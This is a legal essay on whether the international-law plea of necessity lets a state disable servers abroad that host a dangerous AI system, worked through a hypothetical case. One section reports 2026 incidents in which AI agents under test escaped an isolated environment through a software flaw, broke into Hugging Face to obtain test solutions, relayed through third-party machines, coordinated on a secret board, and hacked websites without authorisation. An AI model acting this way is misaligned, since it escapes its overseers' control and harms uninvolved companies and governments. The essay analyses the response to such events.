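# The plea of necessity as a legal basis for disabling foreign servers that host a dangerous AI system

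## The plea of necessity and the case of a dangerous AI system on foreign servers

The plea of necessity is a defence in international law. A state that has acted against an obligation to another state can argue that this was the only way to protect something essential from a grave and imminent danger. If the plea succeeds, the act is not wrongful. Governments have raised it over unpaid debts and a half-built dam. Unlike several other defences, it does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. It could therefore appeal to a government that wants to shut down a dangerous AI system in a data centre abroad, when the host country has broken no rule and may even be trying to help.

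Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001, sets out the plea of necessity. Rule 26 of Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 restatement in which a group of experts applied existing international law to cyber operations, also sets out the plea. Neither text is a treaty, so their authority rests on the claim that they record customary law, which arises from what states do in the belief that they are legally bound to do it. In 1997, the International Court of Justice accepted that the main conditions of the plea, as they appeared in an earlier draft of Article 25, reflect customary law.

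### Wrongful acts and the six defences

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it.

The conduct of a ministry, an army or an intelligence agency is attributed to the state because these are organs of the state. A private company's conduct usually isn't, but there are exceptions, such as when the company exercises governmental authority, the state directs or controls the conduct, or the state later adopts it as its own. A government is therefore responsible for the act if its cyber agency disables servers abroad. Harm caused by a private firm's AI system is not attributed to a country merely because the system runs in a data centre there.

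A state that switches off servers in another country without permission most plausibly violates that country's sovereignty. Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the two kinds of violation recognised in Tallinn Manual 2.0, which are infringing the other state's territorial integrity and interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions. Lawyers still debate whether customary international law contains a free-standing duty to respect sovereignty, and van Benthem assumes that it does. If it does not, and the operation breaches no other rule, the state that switched off the servers needs no defence.

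Lawyers call a duty of this kind a primary rule, because it sets out what states must or must not do. The Articles deal mainly with secondary rules, which the opening of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) describes as the general conditions for holding a state responsible and the legal consequences that follow. Necessity is a secondary rule, so it leaves the primary duty in place. A state that pleads necessity accepts in effect that it acted against an obligation, but argues that the act was not wrongful. Once the danger has passed, the state must again comply fully with the obligation, and a successful plea does not settle whether it must pay for the damage.

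The Articles contain six such defences, which they call circumstances precluding wrongfulness:

- Consent: the other state agreed to the act.
- Self-defence: the act is a lawful response to an armed attack.
- Countermeasures: the act responds to a wrong that the other state committed first, and aims to make that state comply with the law.
- Force majeure: an irresistible force or unforeseen event made it materially impossible to comply.
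- Distress: an official had no other reasonable way to save his or her own life, or the lives of people in the official's care.
- Necessity: the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

The International Law Commission's (2007) commentary on the Articles distinguishes necessity from the other defences. Unlike consent, self-defence and countermeasures, necessity does not depend on the earlier conduct of the state that suffers the act. Force majeure excuses involuntary conduct, whereas a state that pleads necessity chose to act. Distress concerns lives in an official's charge, while necessity concerns the essential interests of a state or of the international community as a whole. Because of these features, the Commission concluded that the plea will "only rarely be available". None of the defences can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a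 rule from which no departure is allowed, so necessity could not excuse an operation that amounted to aggression.

### Article 25 and Rule 26

The Commission wrote Article 25 in the negative. Necessity "may not be invoked" unless the state meets every condition, and the Commission explained that it chose this form to stress how exceptional the plea is and to guard against abuse. In plain words, the conditions are these:

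1. An essential interest is at stake. The Commission drew up no list, since what is essential depends on all the circumstances. The interest may belong to the state, to its people or to the international community.
2. A grave and imminent peril threatens that interest. The state must establish the peril objectively, and a fear that something might happen is too little. Some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.
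3. The act is the only way to safeguard the interest. Any other lawful means excludes the plea, even a costlier or less convenient one, and cooperation with other states counts as a means. Whatever goes beyond the strictly necessary is not covered.
4. The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state or states to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
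5. The obligation does not itself rule out necessity, expressly or by implication.
6. The acting state has not contributed to the situation. Only a substantial contribution bars the plea; an incidental or peripheral one does not.

Rule 26, by contrast, is worded as a permission. A state "may act" on the plea when acts, whether cyber in nature or not, present a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest and its response is the sole means of safeguarding that interest. In *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, Schaller (2017) compared the two texts and found two conditions missing from the wording of Rule 26: the protection of other states' essential interests, and the bar on a state that contributed to the situation. The Manual's experts treat both conditions as integral parts of the Rule in their commentary. Schaller concludes that the two texts do not differ in substance, and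 that Rule 26 is stricter than its wording suggests.

He is probably right about the substance, but the wording could still do harm. An official who has a few hours and only the text of Rule 26 will read it as a permission with three conditions. Article 25 starts from a prohibition, so an official using it has to ask who else depends on the servers and whether the state helped to cause the situation. Schaller similarly fears that states will use the plea as a pretext for interfering with foreign infrastructure, and that conflicts will escalate as a result.

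Rule 26 differs from Article 25 in two smaller ways. First, it omits the exclusion for obligations that themselves rule out necessity. Schaller does not count this as a discrepancy, and it should make little difference, because a treaty that excludes the plea binds its parties whatever a manual provides. Second, Rule 26 refers to "acts" that present a peril, whereas Article 25 refers only to the peril. One could ask whether the behaviour of an AI system that nobody directed is an act, but that question does not arise under Article 25. A flood can create a state of necessity, so a malfunctioning machine presumably can too.

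### How an AI system runs on rented servers

A trained AI model is a set of very large files. To use it, someone loads the files onto servers with specialised chips and runs a program that passes requests to the model and returns its output. If that program also lets the model issue commands, open network connections and take many steps without a person approving each one, engineers call the result an agent.

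Most organisations that run such systems rent at least some of the servers, often from a provider in another country, and control them over the internet through an account. One building may hold the servers of hundreds of customers, who share its power supply, cooling and network lines. The developer of the model, the customer who rents the servers, the owner of the building and the people the system affects can therefore be in four different countries.

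Because customers control rented servers remotely, a system running on them can also be stopped from abroad. Anyone who obtains the right credentials, or finds a flaw in the software, can log in, halt the program, erase the model's files and lock the customer out. This method is selective, but the intruder must know which servers to target and find a way in. A cruder method is to disable the network equipment that serves the whole building, which cuts off every customer there. Neither method affects copies held elsewhere. The model's files can be duplicated, and a system with access to the internet and another rented account may be running on other servers before anyone stops the original.

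### The incidents of 2026

Until this year most of that was hypothetical. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. In Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) the company described the intrusion as driven "end to end" by an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Its investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning whose model it was, according to Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*

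Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability with some of their safeguards reduced. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software between them and the internet and reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke in to get them. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the activity.

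The agents also used computers that belonged to neither company. Hugging Face described a code-testing environment on a third party's infrastructure, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the models used this environment as a launchpad. The infrastructure belonged to Modal Labs, a New York firm that rents out computing power. Its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that Modal's platform had no flaw and that a customer had left open an entry point through which anyone on the internet could run code. OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that its models had entered during the incident. The models used one account as a relay and staging path and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

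If a government had cut the relay in July, it would have acted against a machine whose owner had only rented it to a careless customer, and before anyone outside OpenAI knew who had built the agents. That ignorance would not rule out a plea of necessity because, as Schaller notes, the plea does not require the acting state to attribute the danger to anyone.

Most of this account comes from the companies involved. In August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an analysis that describes how the agents coordinated on a secret message board. OpenAI had requested the analysis and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

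Van Benthem's post on EJIL: Talk! collects press reports of other cases that have since come to light. In the spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In late September, the press reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. Anthropic, a rival developer, has acknowledged four incidents with its own models. The Australian case is the closest to a dispute between states because the victim was a government. Still, none of the reported incidents resembles a grave peril to an essential interest. Weil calls the harm to Hugging Face non-catastrophic and compensable, and uses a hypothetical in which the same escape targets critical infrastructure to illustrate harm that is catastrophic and cannot be compensated.

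The published record suggests that no state has yet pleaded necessity over an AI system, but it does not settle the question. In 2017, Schaller knew of no state practice that showed how governments invoke necessity in response to cyber incidents of any kind. More recently, Lahmann found in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* that a growing number of states accept in principle that the plea applies to such emergencies, which does not show that any of them has invoked it. On 2 October 2026, van Benthem wrote that the AI incidents had so far involved companies, or companies and governments, and that they might engage relations between states in the not-too-distant future. Because one state makes the plea against another, her description makes it unlikely that a case had already occurred.

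### The worked case

The facts of the following hypothetical case stay the same throughout. State A, the acting state, wants to disable an AI system that runs on servers in State H, the host state. H has breached no obligation in connection with the system, so it is a blameless host state.

| Fact | What it bears on |
| --- | --- |
| A company in A built the AI system. | Whether A contributed to the situation |
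| The system occupies 400 of the 10,000 servers in a data centre in H. A company from State I owns the data centre. | Whose rights the operation affects, and who may claim afterwards |
| The system is disrupting 30 hospitals in A. A expects it to reach the controls of A's electricity grid in 6 hours. | Essential interest; grave and imminent peril |
| H says that a court order to shut the system down will take 48 hours. | Only way |
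| The building also runs H's emergency calls and a payment processor used in State T. | Serious impairment of other states' essential interests |
| A suspects that copies are running in two more countries. | Whether disabling these servers would safeguard the interest at all |
| A can disable the 400 servers remotely, at a loss of 3 million euros to others. | Only way; compensation |
| A can instead cut off the whole building for 12 hours, at a loss of 60 million euros to others. | Only way; serious impairment; compensation |

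The AI system runs on 4% of the building's servers. Cutting off the whole building would cost twenty times as much as disabling those servers alone, and would put H's emergency line out of service for half a day. Even if H's court order comes on time, it will arrive 42 hours after the system is due to reach the grid.

A is more certain of some of these points than others. The disruption of the 30 hospitals has already begun, but the 6-hour figure is a forecast, and A has not confirmed its suspicion about the copies.

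## Choosing necessity over other legal grounds when the host state is blameless

State A's legal adviser would normally consider necessity last, because A would have to meet every condition of Article 25 to rely on it. The adviser would first ask whether H might consent, whether the operation would break any rule, whether H has committed a wrong that entitles A to take countermeasures, and whether the system's activity amounts to an armed attack, which would allow A to act in self-defence.

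Of the two remaining defences, force majeure does not fit because A would be acting by choice, and distress does not fit because the patients in A's hospitals are not in the care of its cyber agency. France has nevertheless mentioned distress alongside necessity as an option against cyberattacks that fall short of an armed attack, according to the national statements in *Plea of necessity* by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre on cyber defence in Tallinn.

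### Consent, and acts that need no defence

Consent from the host state, H, is the safest legal ground for the acting state, A, and it remains largely available when the AI system acts on no state's orders. A government that had sent hackers abroad would have a reason to refuse consent, but H has no such reason and may want the system gone as much as A does.

Relying on consent presents practical obstacles. The United Nations text of Article 20 refers to valid consent to "a given act", so A must describe the operation it intends. Permission to disable 400 servers would not cover cutting off the building. H's law may not allow its ministers to let a foreign agency into a private company's computers before a court has ruled. The company that owns the data centre could switch off its own machines, but it cannot consent in H's place. If copies of the system are running in two more countries,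 A also needs the consent of those governments.

Without H's consent, A could still turn to retorsion, which means acts that are unfriendly but lawful. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, give two examples. The United States expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions after Russia meddled in its 2016 election, and in 2020 the European Union imposed travel bans and asset freezes on six people and three entities over several cyber operations. They think retorsion has limited effect, whether the opponent is a state or a private group. It has almost none against an AI system, which can't be expelled or banned from travel. Putting pressure on H wouldn't help either, because H is already trying to shut the system down.

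A can also act inside its own borders. *Beyond State-Centrism* (Schmitt and Watts, 2016) notes that a state may block or limit access by people abroad. A could therefore refuse traffic from the data centre without needing a defence. If that were enough to protect the hospitals and the grid, A would have a lawful alternative and could not plead necessity.

The remote operation itself might be lawful, depending on how much interference sovereignty forbids. Britain denies that sovereignty is a rule a state can breach. Most governments that have taken a position disagree, but they differ on the threshold. CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, a legal analysis of an invented cyber dispute, sets out the range of views. France considers any unauthorised penetration of a state's systems a breach. Tallinn Manual 2.0 counts a loss of functionality as damage, but records no agreement on how much loss is required.

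Schmitt and Watts would find a violation where the owner has to replace components or reinstall an operating system or essential data. They would also find one where a state enters a system without authority and alters or destroys data. They treat temporary denial-of-service attacks, which block a service by flooding it with traffic, as uncertain.

These tests fit the two options in the worked case rather badly. Erasing the model's files from 400 servers destroys data, so Schmitt and Watts would call it a violation. Cutting the building's connection for 12 hours destroys nothing, so its status might be uncertain, although it costs others twenty times as much. The disconnection is probably a violation too because it affects H's emergency number, and the Manual's experts also treated interference with services needed for inherently governmental functions as a violation. An adviser should not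 rely on a threshold this unsettled, because if A assumes that it needs no defence and a judge later disagrees, A will have collected none of the evidence that a defence requires.

### Countermeasures and the duty of diligence

A can take countermeasures against H only if H has committed a wrong. The AI system's conduct qualifies only if it counts as H's conduct, and the usual test for that is demanding. According to Schmitt and Watts, a state has "effective control" of a private group if it determines the specific operations and can approve or veto them. Financing, training and equipping the group is not enough. CCDCOE also describes a looser test of "overall control", which comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and applies to organised groups, but it still requires the state to help organise, coordinate or plan the group's operations. If the AI system chose its own targets,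 no government meets either test. Running on servers in H does not make the system's conduct H's either, since CCDCOE considers that even launching an operation from a government's own network is not enough, by itself, to attribute the operation to that government.

A's better argument is that H failed to stop harm coming from its territory. Under Tallinn Manual 2.0, the duty of due diligence requires a state to take all feasible measures to end cyber operations from its territory that affect the rights of other states and have serious adverse consequences for them. A host state that breaches this duty has committed a wrong of its own. The injured state may then hack the servers as a countermeasure, because a countermeasure need not involve the same obligation that the host state broke.

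So a failure of diligence is enough in principle, but governments dispute whether the duty exists in cyberspace. Israel denies it for lack of state practice, while Germany affirms it, relying on the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel* judgment. Where the duty does exist, it requires a state to do only what is reasonable. Schmitt and Watts say that a state that could stop an attack only by shutting down large parts of its national network may take that damage into account. Arimatsu and Schmitt add that a state without the means to end the operation is not in breach, and need not accept help from the victim. H could therefore turn away A's engineers and still be blameless.

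A countermeasure must also be proportionate. According to Schmitt and Watts, A must measure its response against H's failure of diligence, not the harm done by the attacker. If H's only fault were asking its court for an order some hours late, A would struggle to show that a 60-million-euro blackout was proportionate. Schaller points out that a countermeasure against H also cannot justify violating the rights of a third state, and shared infrastructure makes such side effects likely.

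Finally, A bears the risk of a mistake. A state that takes countermeasures against a state that was not responsible acts unlawfully itself, even if its attribution was reasonable at the time. This makes countermeasures risky for a government that does not yet know who built or released the system.

### Self-defence without a state attacker

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice limited that term to the gravest uses of force, whereas the United States applies it to any use of force. The difference matters for cyber operations. The first Tallinn Manual classed Stuxnet, the 2010 operation against Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, as a use of force, but only some of its experts thought it grave enough to be an armed attack. A blackout without physical damage would be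 even harder to classify as one. In 2021, Arimatsu and Schmitt knew of only one country, France, that had openly said an operation that destroyed nothing and injured no one could justify a forceful response.

Another dispute is whether a group without state backing can commit an armed attack. Before September 2001, the prevailing view was that a state had to be behind the attackers or substantially involved with them. Al-Qaeda had no such backing, yet the UN Security Council, NATO and many governments treated the United States as entitled to defend itself. The International Court of Justice seemed uneasy with extending self-defence in this way in a 2004 advisory opinion and a 2005 judgment. Schaller accepts the extension, noting that the wording of Article 51 does not limit armed attacks to those by states.

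Even a government that agrees with Schaller on this point has to explain why it may act inside a country that attacked nobody. The United States and some others say a state may do so if the territorial state is unwilling or unable to deal with the attackers. France has rejected this theory for cyber operations. The theory would not help A much anyway, since H is willing to act and says it can do so in 48 hours.

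This whole debate has been about groups of people who meant to attack. When an AI system malfunctions, there may be no person who intended an attack. A would first have to win the arguments about gravity, non-state actors and territory, and then persuade a court that an armed attack can occur without an attacker. It would also be claiming a right to use force as the justification for a remote operation that may involve no force.

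### Why the plea reaches a blameless host state

Arimatsu and Schmitt describe a case in which the other grounds fail. A private group conducts hostile cyber operations from one state against another. The group's conduct is not attributable to the territorial state, which can do nothing to stop the operations and so has not breached its duty of diligence. Because the territorial state has committed no wrong, the victim state cannot take countermeasures. If self-defence requires the involvement of a state, the victim cannot rely on that either. It may still be able to act against the group inside the territorial state on the basis of necessity, provided that the threat to an essential interest is grave and the other conditions are met.

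They were writing about hackers and terrorists, but their reasoning does not depend on the group being human. H also differs from their territorial state in that it can stop the system, but not until 42 hours after the system is due to reach A's grid. Arimatsu and Schmitt would deny the plea to a victim whose host state is both willing and able to end the operation. Whether H counts as able must depend on the deadline, because a shutdown after the grid has failed does not protect it.

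Article 25 contains no condition about fault because necessity rests on a different idea from countermeasures, which are meant to make a wrongdoer comply and so require one. A court that hears a plea of necessity considers the danger, the alternatives and the harm the act did to others. It does not need to find that the host state or anyone else caused the danger. Schmitt and Watts therefore allow a state to hack back on this basis even if the host state has breached no obligation.

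Necessity gives A this freedom only if A can show that an essential interest was at stake, a condition that the other grounds lack. States can take countermeasures over a fairly trivial breach, and they can defend themselves against an armed attack whatever the attackers hit.

Norway gave an example in 2021 that comes close to the worked case. It said that when someone carries out an internationally wrongful cyber operation through computers in a third country, the victim may sometimes disrupt the attack with its own operation, even if this violates the third country's sovereignty. The statement clearly supports action on the territory of a blameless state. But the operation in the example is internationally wrongful, which means that some other state is responsible for it. The example does not cover a case in which no state is responsible, which may arise when an AI system acts on no state's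 orders.

H has a serious objection, because the plea lets A, whose hospitals and grid are in danger, shift part of the harm to people in H who had nothing to do with the danger. Schaller fears abuse of the plea for the same reason. He quotes James Crawford, who guided the Articles to completion, as placing necessity at the "outer edge" of what international law tolerates.

The best answer is that the plea limits the harm A can impose on H. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that A loses the plea if its operation would seriously impair an essential interest of H, even if the danger to A is far greater. A may therefore impose expense and inconvenience on an innocent country, but not an emergency comparable to its own. This answers most of the objection about fairness but less of the objection about abuse, because A judges its own danger, in a hurry, before any court is involved. Schaller wants states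 to agree on procedures for such cases, including consultation and notification. When the host state also wants the system stopped, consultation may take only a telephone call, and a government will have trouble justifying a failure to consult.

### Acting before anyone knows who is responsible

Germany's 2021 position paper, as reproduced by CCDCOE, accepts that a state may invoke necessity before it has clearly established the origin of a cyber measure and before it has assessed the full damage. Germany adds that states should always try to clarify who is responsible, so that they can substantiate their grounds for acting. The Netherlands similarly holds that a state can plead necessity without having traced the damage to its exact source or found another state responsible.

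This matters a good deal for AI systems. In July 2026, five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion and OpenAI's disclosure that its own models were behind it. A government with six hours to act could not have waited for that disclosure.

The German statement mainly helps A justify acting without knowing who built the system or who set it running. A still has to know which machines to disable. If A switches off a relay while the system itself runs elsewhere, it has violated H's sovereignty without protecting anything. This would be an easy mistake to make, since the agents in the July incident used another company's machine as a relay.

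Germany's advice to keep investigating is also prudent because the findings could undermine the acting state's plea. A state that contributed substantially to the situation cannot rely on necessity, and in the worked case the developer is a company in A.

### Whether necessity justifies the act or only excuses it

Lawyers disagree about what a successful plea of necessity does. In domestic criminal law, a justification means that the act was permitted in the circumstances, while an excuse means that the act was wrong but the person does not deserve blame for it.

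The wording of Article 25 supports reading necessity as a justification rather than an excuse. It describes necessity as a ground for precluding the wrongfulness of an act, and Opinio Juris' *Emerging Voices* (2015), a post on an international law blog, treats this as the language of justification. If the act was not wrongful, there is nothing to excuse. The conditions of the plea support the same reading. The acting state must protect an essential interest and may not seriously impair an essential interest of others, so a successful plea will usually involve an act that prevented more harm than it caused, and it would be odd to call such an act wrong.

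The first argument for treating necessity as an excuse is that H keeps its right to decide what happens on its territory even when A is in trouble. If A's operation were simply lawful, the extent of H's rights would depend on the condition of A's power grid. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Key debates* summarises a broader argument that Vaughan Lowe made in 1999. He thought the Commission could have treated such conduct as wrongful but excused. An injured state may give up its claim to reparation, but releasing another state from its obligation to obey the law is a different matter, and the wider community has an interest in whether states obey it. Arimatsu and Schmitt make the related point that a justification tends to legitimise breaking the rule, whereas an excuse leaves the rule unchanged.

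Arimatsu and Schmitt also suggest that necessity looks like an excuse if it temporarily suspends the obligation. This is doubtful, because a state whose obligation is suspended has breached nothing and so needs no excuse.

Official texts use both "justification" and "excuse". The International Law Commission described the six circumstances as a shield against an otherwise well-founded claim, and said that they provide "a justification or excuse" for non-performance without annulling the obligation. Its commentary on Article 25 describes necessity as available "to excuse" non-performance. The Netherlands speaks of justification, and Sweden repeats the Commission's sentence about excuse. Arimatsu and Schmitt find no state practice clear enough to settle the matter. The wording of Article 25 probably favors justification, but the Commission's commentary allows both readings, and these governments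 do not seem to have chosen their words with this dispute in mind.

The choice could affect whether H may resist. *Excuse*, an encyclopedia entry on criminal law theory, gives the example of a prison escape. Guards have no right to stop a prisoner whose escape is justified, but they may stop one who merely has an excuse. By that logic, H could resist an excused operation but not a justified one.

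The analogy is weaker between states. H has authority over the computers on its territory, so it needs no special permission to change passwords, repair a flaw or lock A's agency out. The distinction would matter more if H hacked the agency in return and called this a countermeasure, because countermeasures require a wrong by A. In practice, H's engineers may see only an intrusion and restore the system that A has just stopped, which is another reason for A to tell H what it is doing.

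Whether other states can help may matter more. Many countries lack the skills for a remote operation of this kind, and Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008 both sought foreign assistance when they came under cyberattack. Arimatsu and Schmitt reason that if necessity is a justification, a third state may assist at the victim's request and within the limits the victim sets. If it is an excuse, only the victim can invoke it, and the helper may be responsible for its part in a wrongful act. They warn that allowing collective action could bring powerful states into the dispute, but that banning it would encourage victims to describe cyber operations as armed attacks, because self-defence allows allies to join in.

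A helper could sometimes avoid the problem by making its own plea of necessity, if the same AI system also threatens the helper's hospitals or an essential interest of the international community as a whole. It would then have to satisfy every condition of Article 25 itself.

The dispute has less effect on who bears the cost. Article 27 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) leaves open the question of compensation for material loss, whichever defence a state invokes. It is easier to explain why A should pay if its act was wrong but excused. But one can also hold that A was entitled to act and should still compensate an innocent party for its loss of 3 million euros.

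### The choice in the worked case

| Ground | Position on the facts | What A's adviser should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | H has neither agreed nor refused. It has said only that a court order will take 48 hours. | Ask H at once for permission to disable the 400 servers. |
| Lawful measures | A may block traffic at its own border. Erasing files in H probably violates H's sovereignty. | Block the traffic, and assume that the remote operation needs a defence. |
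| Countermeasures | H has breached no obligation. | Drop this ground. |
| Self-defence | The harm is serious, but no state is behind it and perhaps no person intended it. | Do not rely on it. |
| Necessity | H's innocence is no obstacle. | Prepare the evidence for each condition of Article 25. |

Pleading countermeasures as well, in case necessity fails, would do A more harm than good. A would have to accuse H of neglect while asking H for permission, and H could rebut the accusation by producing its application to the court.

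If H consents in time, that consent is A's defence against H, as long as A stays within what H permitted. H's consent does not bind State T, where people use the payment processor housed in the same building. If A's operation breaches an obligation to T, A will need a separate defence, probably necessity again.

If H refuses, A can no longer rely on consent but can still plead necessity. H's reason for refusing then matters. If a minister says that the paperwork is incomplete, A has little reason to hold back, but if the minister says that A's method will cut off the country's emergency calls, A then knows that it may fail another condition of Article 25.

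## Whether necessity can cover a remote operation that stays below force

If H has not consented by the time A must act, A's adviser has to identify the obligation that the operation would breach. A state pleads necessity for the breach of a particular obligation, so the plea may cover a violation of H's sovereignty but not a violation of the ban on force. Which obligation A breaches depends on what its agency does to the machines, since "switching off the servers" could mean pausing a program, erasing the disks or destroying the chips.

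### The duties that a remote shutdown may breach

*The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024) distinguishes two positions on when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. Under "pure" sovereignty, merely penetrating a computer system in another country is a violation. Under "relative" sovereignty, the intrusion must also cause some harm, such as physical damage or an equivalent loss of function. Until early 2024, most states that had taken a position held the relative view, including the United States, Germany and New Zealand. Only France, Iran and Switzerland held the pure view. Then the African Union, which has 55 member states, endorsed pure sovereignty in a common position.

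These labels make the division look cleaner than it is. In a 2021 statement that Arimatsu and Schmitt quote, Switzerland wrote that the definition of a violation had not yet been conclusively clarified, and it listed lost functionality and deleted data among the points under debate. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in a 2016 speech that remote operations on devices abroad were not automatically unlawful, particularly if they had little or no effect, but he accepted that some could be (Visek 2024, in *International Law and Cyberspace*).

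The New Zealand government takes the view most helpful to A in *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025). It accepts that a rule of territorial sovereignty applies to cyber operations, but holds that the rule does not prohibit "necessary measures, with minimally destructive effects" against the harmful activity of malicious cyber actors. If a court agreed, A could probably pause the system on the 400 servers without breaching any duty to H, and would not need to plead necessity. The 3 million euros in losses to others need not defeat this argument if they result from an interruption, but would count against A if they result from erased data. It is also unclear whether an AI system that acts on nobody's orders is a malicious actor. New Zealand says that the exact boundaries of the rule depend on further state practice.

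A could also violate H's sovereignty without harming anything, by doing a job that belongs to H's government. If A's agency carries out the shutdown before H's court has ruled, H can argue that A has exercised public authority on H's territory. The rule against doing so is strict outside cyberspace. The New Zealand government notes that a state may not send police or conduct official investigations on foreign territory without an exception such as consent. A's best reply is that it was protecting its own hospitals, not enforcing anyone's law. That reply is weaker if A's agency also collects evidence for a prosecution while inside the servers.

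A separate rule forbids a state to intervene in another's affairs by coercion. An operation confined to the 400 servers is hard to call coercive, since H also wants the system gone. Cutting off the whole building is more likely to break this rule. New Zealand would sometimes infer a coercive intention from an operation's effects, and it lists deliberately causing a loss of function in a telecommunications network as an example of possible intervention.

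A can argue that the operation violated no duty and that, if the court disagrees, necessity precludes the wrongfulness. The first argument will be harder to win if H belongs to the African Union, because H will probably maintain that A's first unauthorised login was a violation.

### Why force is probably beyond the plea

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the UN. Article 26 of the Articles on State Responsibility bars all six defences when an act conflicts with a peremptory norm. If the ban on force is such a norm, A cannot plead necessity for a forcible operation, however great the danger to its hospitals.

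Schaller thinks necessity cannot excuse a use of force, because the ban on force is peremptory and any exception must come from a primary rule, such as the right of self-defence or the Security Council's power to authorise force. The International Law Commission gave a related reason in paragraph 21 of its commentary to Article 25, where it said that the plea was not intended to cover conduct that primary rules already regulate and singled out the rules on force. The UN Charter contains its own exceptions for emergencies, and these would mean little if a state that failed to qualify for them could plead necessity instead. Britain spoke of necessity after its forces raided American territory in the *Caroline* affair of 1837, but that was a century before the Charter.

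Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, not the whole ban on force. A peremptory norm allows no exceptions, they reason, yet states may lawfully use force in self-defence, with the Security Council's authority or with the consent of the territorial state. They also conclude that some uses of force are not aggression. On this view, Article 26 would not stop A from pleading necessity for a minor use of force.

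The argument from exceptions is not decisive, because one can define the peremptory norm as a ban on force outside the recognised exceptions, and that norm needs no exceptions of its own. But Arimatsu and Schmitt may still be right about the narrower core, since the Commission's list of accepted peremptory norms also names aggression rather than every use of force. Even then, A could still be barred from pleading necessity, because Article 25 excludes the plea where the obligation itself rules it out, and paragraph 21 is a strong reason to read Article 2(4) as doing so.

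The Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts disagreed on whether necessity can ever justify force, and Arimatsu and Schmitt record the reasoning of both groups. Some experts accepted only self-defence and Security Council authorisation as grounds for force. They added that force by definition harms an essential interest of the state that suffers it, so a forcible operation would also fail another condition of the plea. The other experts would allow force in limited circumstances. Otherwise, they argued, a state might have no recourse against an operation that is too mild to count as an armed attack and that it cannot attribute to any state. They also noted that an operation can count as force without destroying or injuring anything, for example if it permanently stops a system from working.

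Neither argument is fully convincing. The first group is right that a missile strike harms an essential interest, but if force includes permanently disabling a few rented computers, it is hard to see why every use of force must do so. The second group shows that a victim may be left without a remedy, but this does not establish that the law provides one. Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of force. As governments extend the term to more kinds of digital harm, they exclude more operations from the plea of necessity, including some that cause only minor damage.

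The legal scholar Vidmar takes an intermediate position. He treats self-defence, Security Council authorisation and intervention by invitation as justifications for force, and suggests that necessity might excuse humanitarian intervention and perhaps anticipatory self-defence. In his scheme, an excused act remains wrongful and the excuse only reduces the state's responsibility, so other states cannot cite the act as practice supporting a new right to use force. This would protect the ban on force better than a full defence would, but it does not match Article 25, under which necessity precludes wrongfulness. To rely on this excuse, A would have to admit an illegal use of force and ask for leniency.

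Remarks by France and Norway point towards Schaller's answer. In the statements that CCDCOE reproduces, France says that the measures it takes on grounds of distress or necessity "remain peaceful", and Norway describes necessity as temporary non-compliance with obligations "of lesser weight or urgency". It would be odd to count the ban on force among obligations of lesser weight. Neither government was directly addressing the experts' dispute, so these remarks do not settle it, but A's adviser should still assume that necessity cannot justify a use of force.

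### Grading four operations by scale and effects

Governments usually decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a physical operation. New Zealand lists death, serious injury and significant damage to a state's objects or functioning as relevant effects. It would also count later consequences that were intended or reasonably expected.

States and scholars disagree about how far this test reaches beyond physical harm. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, finds that a growing number of states accept purely digital harm as force if its effects are comparable to those of a forcible physical attack. He agrees, and thinks that disabling networks or deleting data can qualify. He does not accept the view of Norway, the Netherlands and a few other states that economic harm alone may be enough,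 because he thinks the Charter's ban is about violence.

Commentators also dispute whether force must reach a minimum level to breach Article 2(4). Tom Ruys and others argue that even small uses of force do. Buchan replies that this view trivialises the ban, which he would apply only to sufficiently serious effects. He cites factors that the African Union uses to judge seriousness: the duration of the attack, the nature and location of the targets, the types of weapons and the extent of the damage.

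The table applies these tests to four ways of stopping the AI system.

| Operation | Immediate result | Violation of sovereignty? | Use of force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspending the system's processes | The program stops, but the files and machines remain intact. | Yes on the pure view, doubtful on the relative view | No |
| Wiping the disks | The owner must reinstall software and restore data. | Probably | Unlikely for 400 servers, but disputed |
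| Wrecking the hardware | The owner must replace the machines. | Yes | Probably, if hundreds of machines are involved |
| Cutting the building's power, with deaths as a result | Every service in the building stops, and people die. | Yes | Almost certainly |

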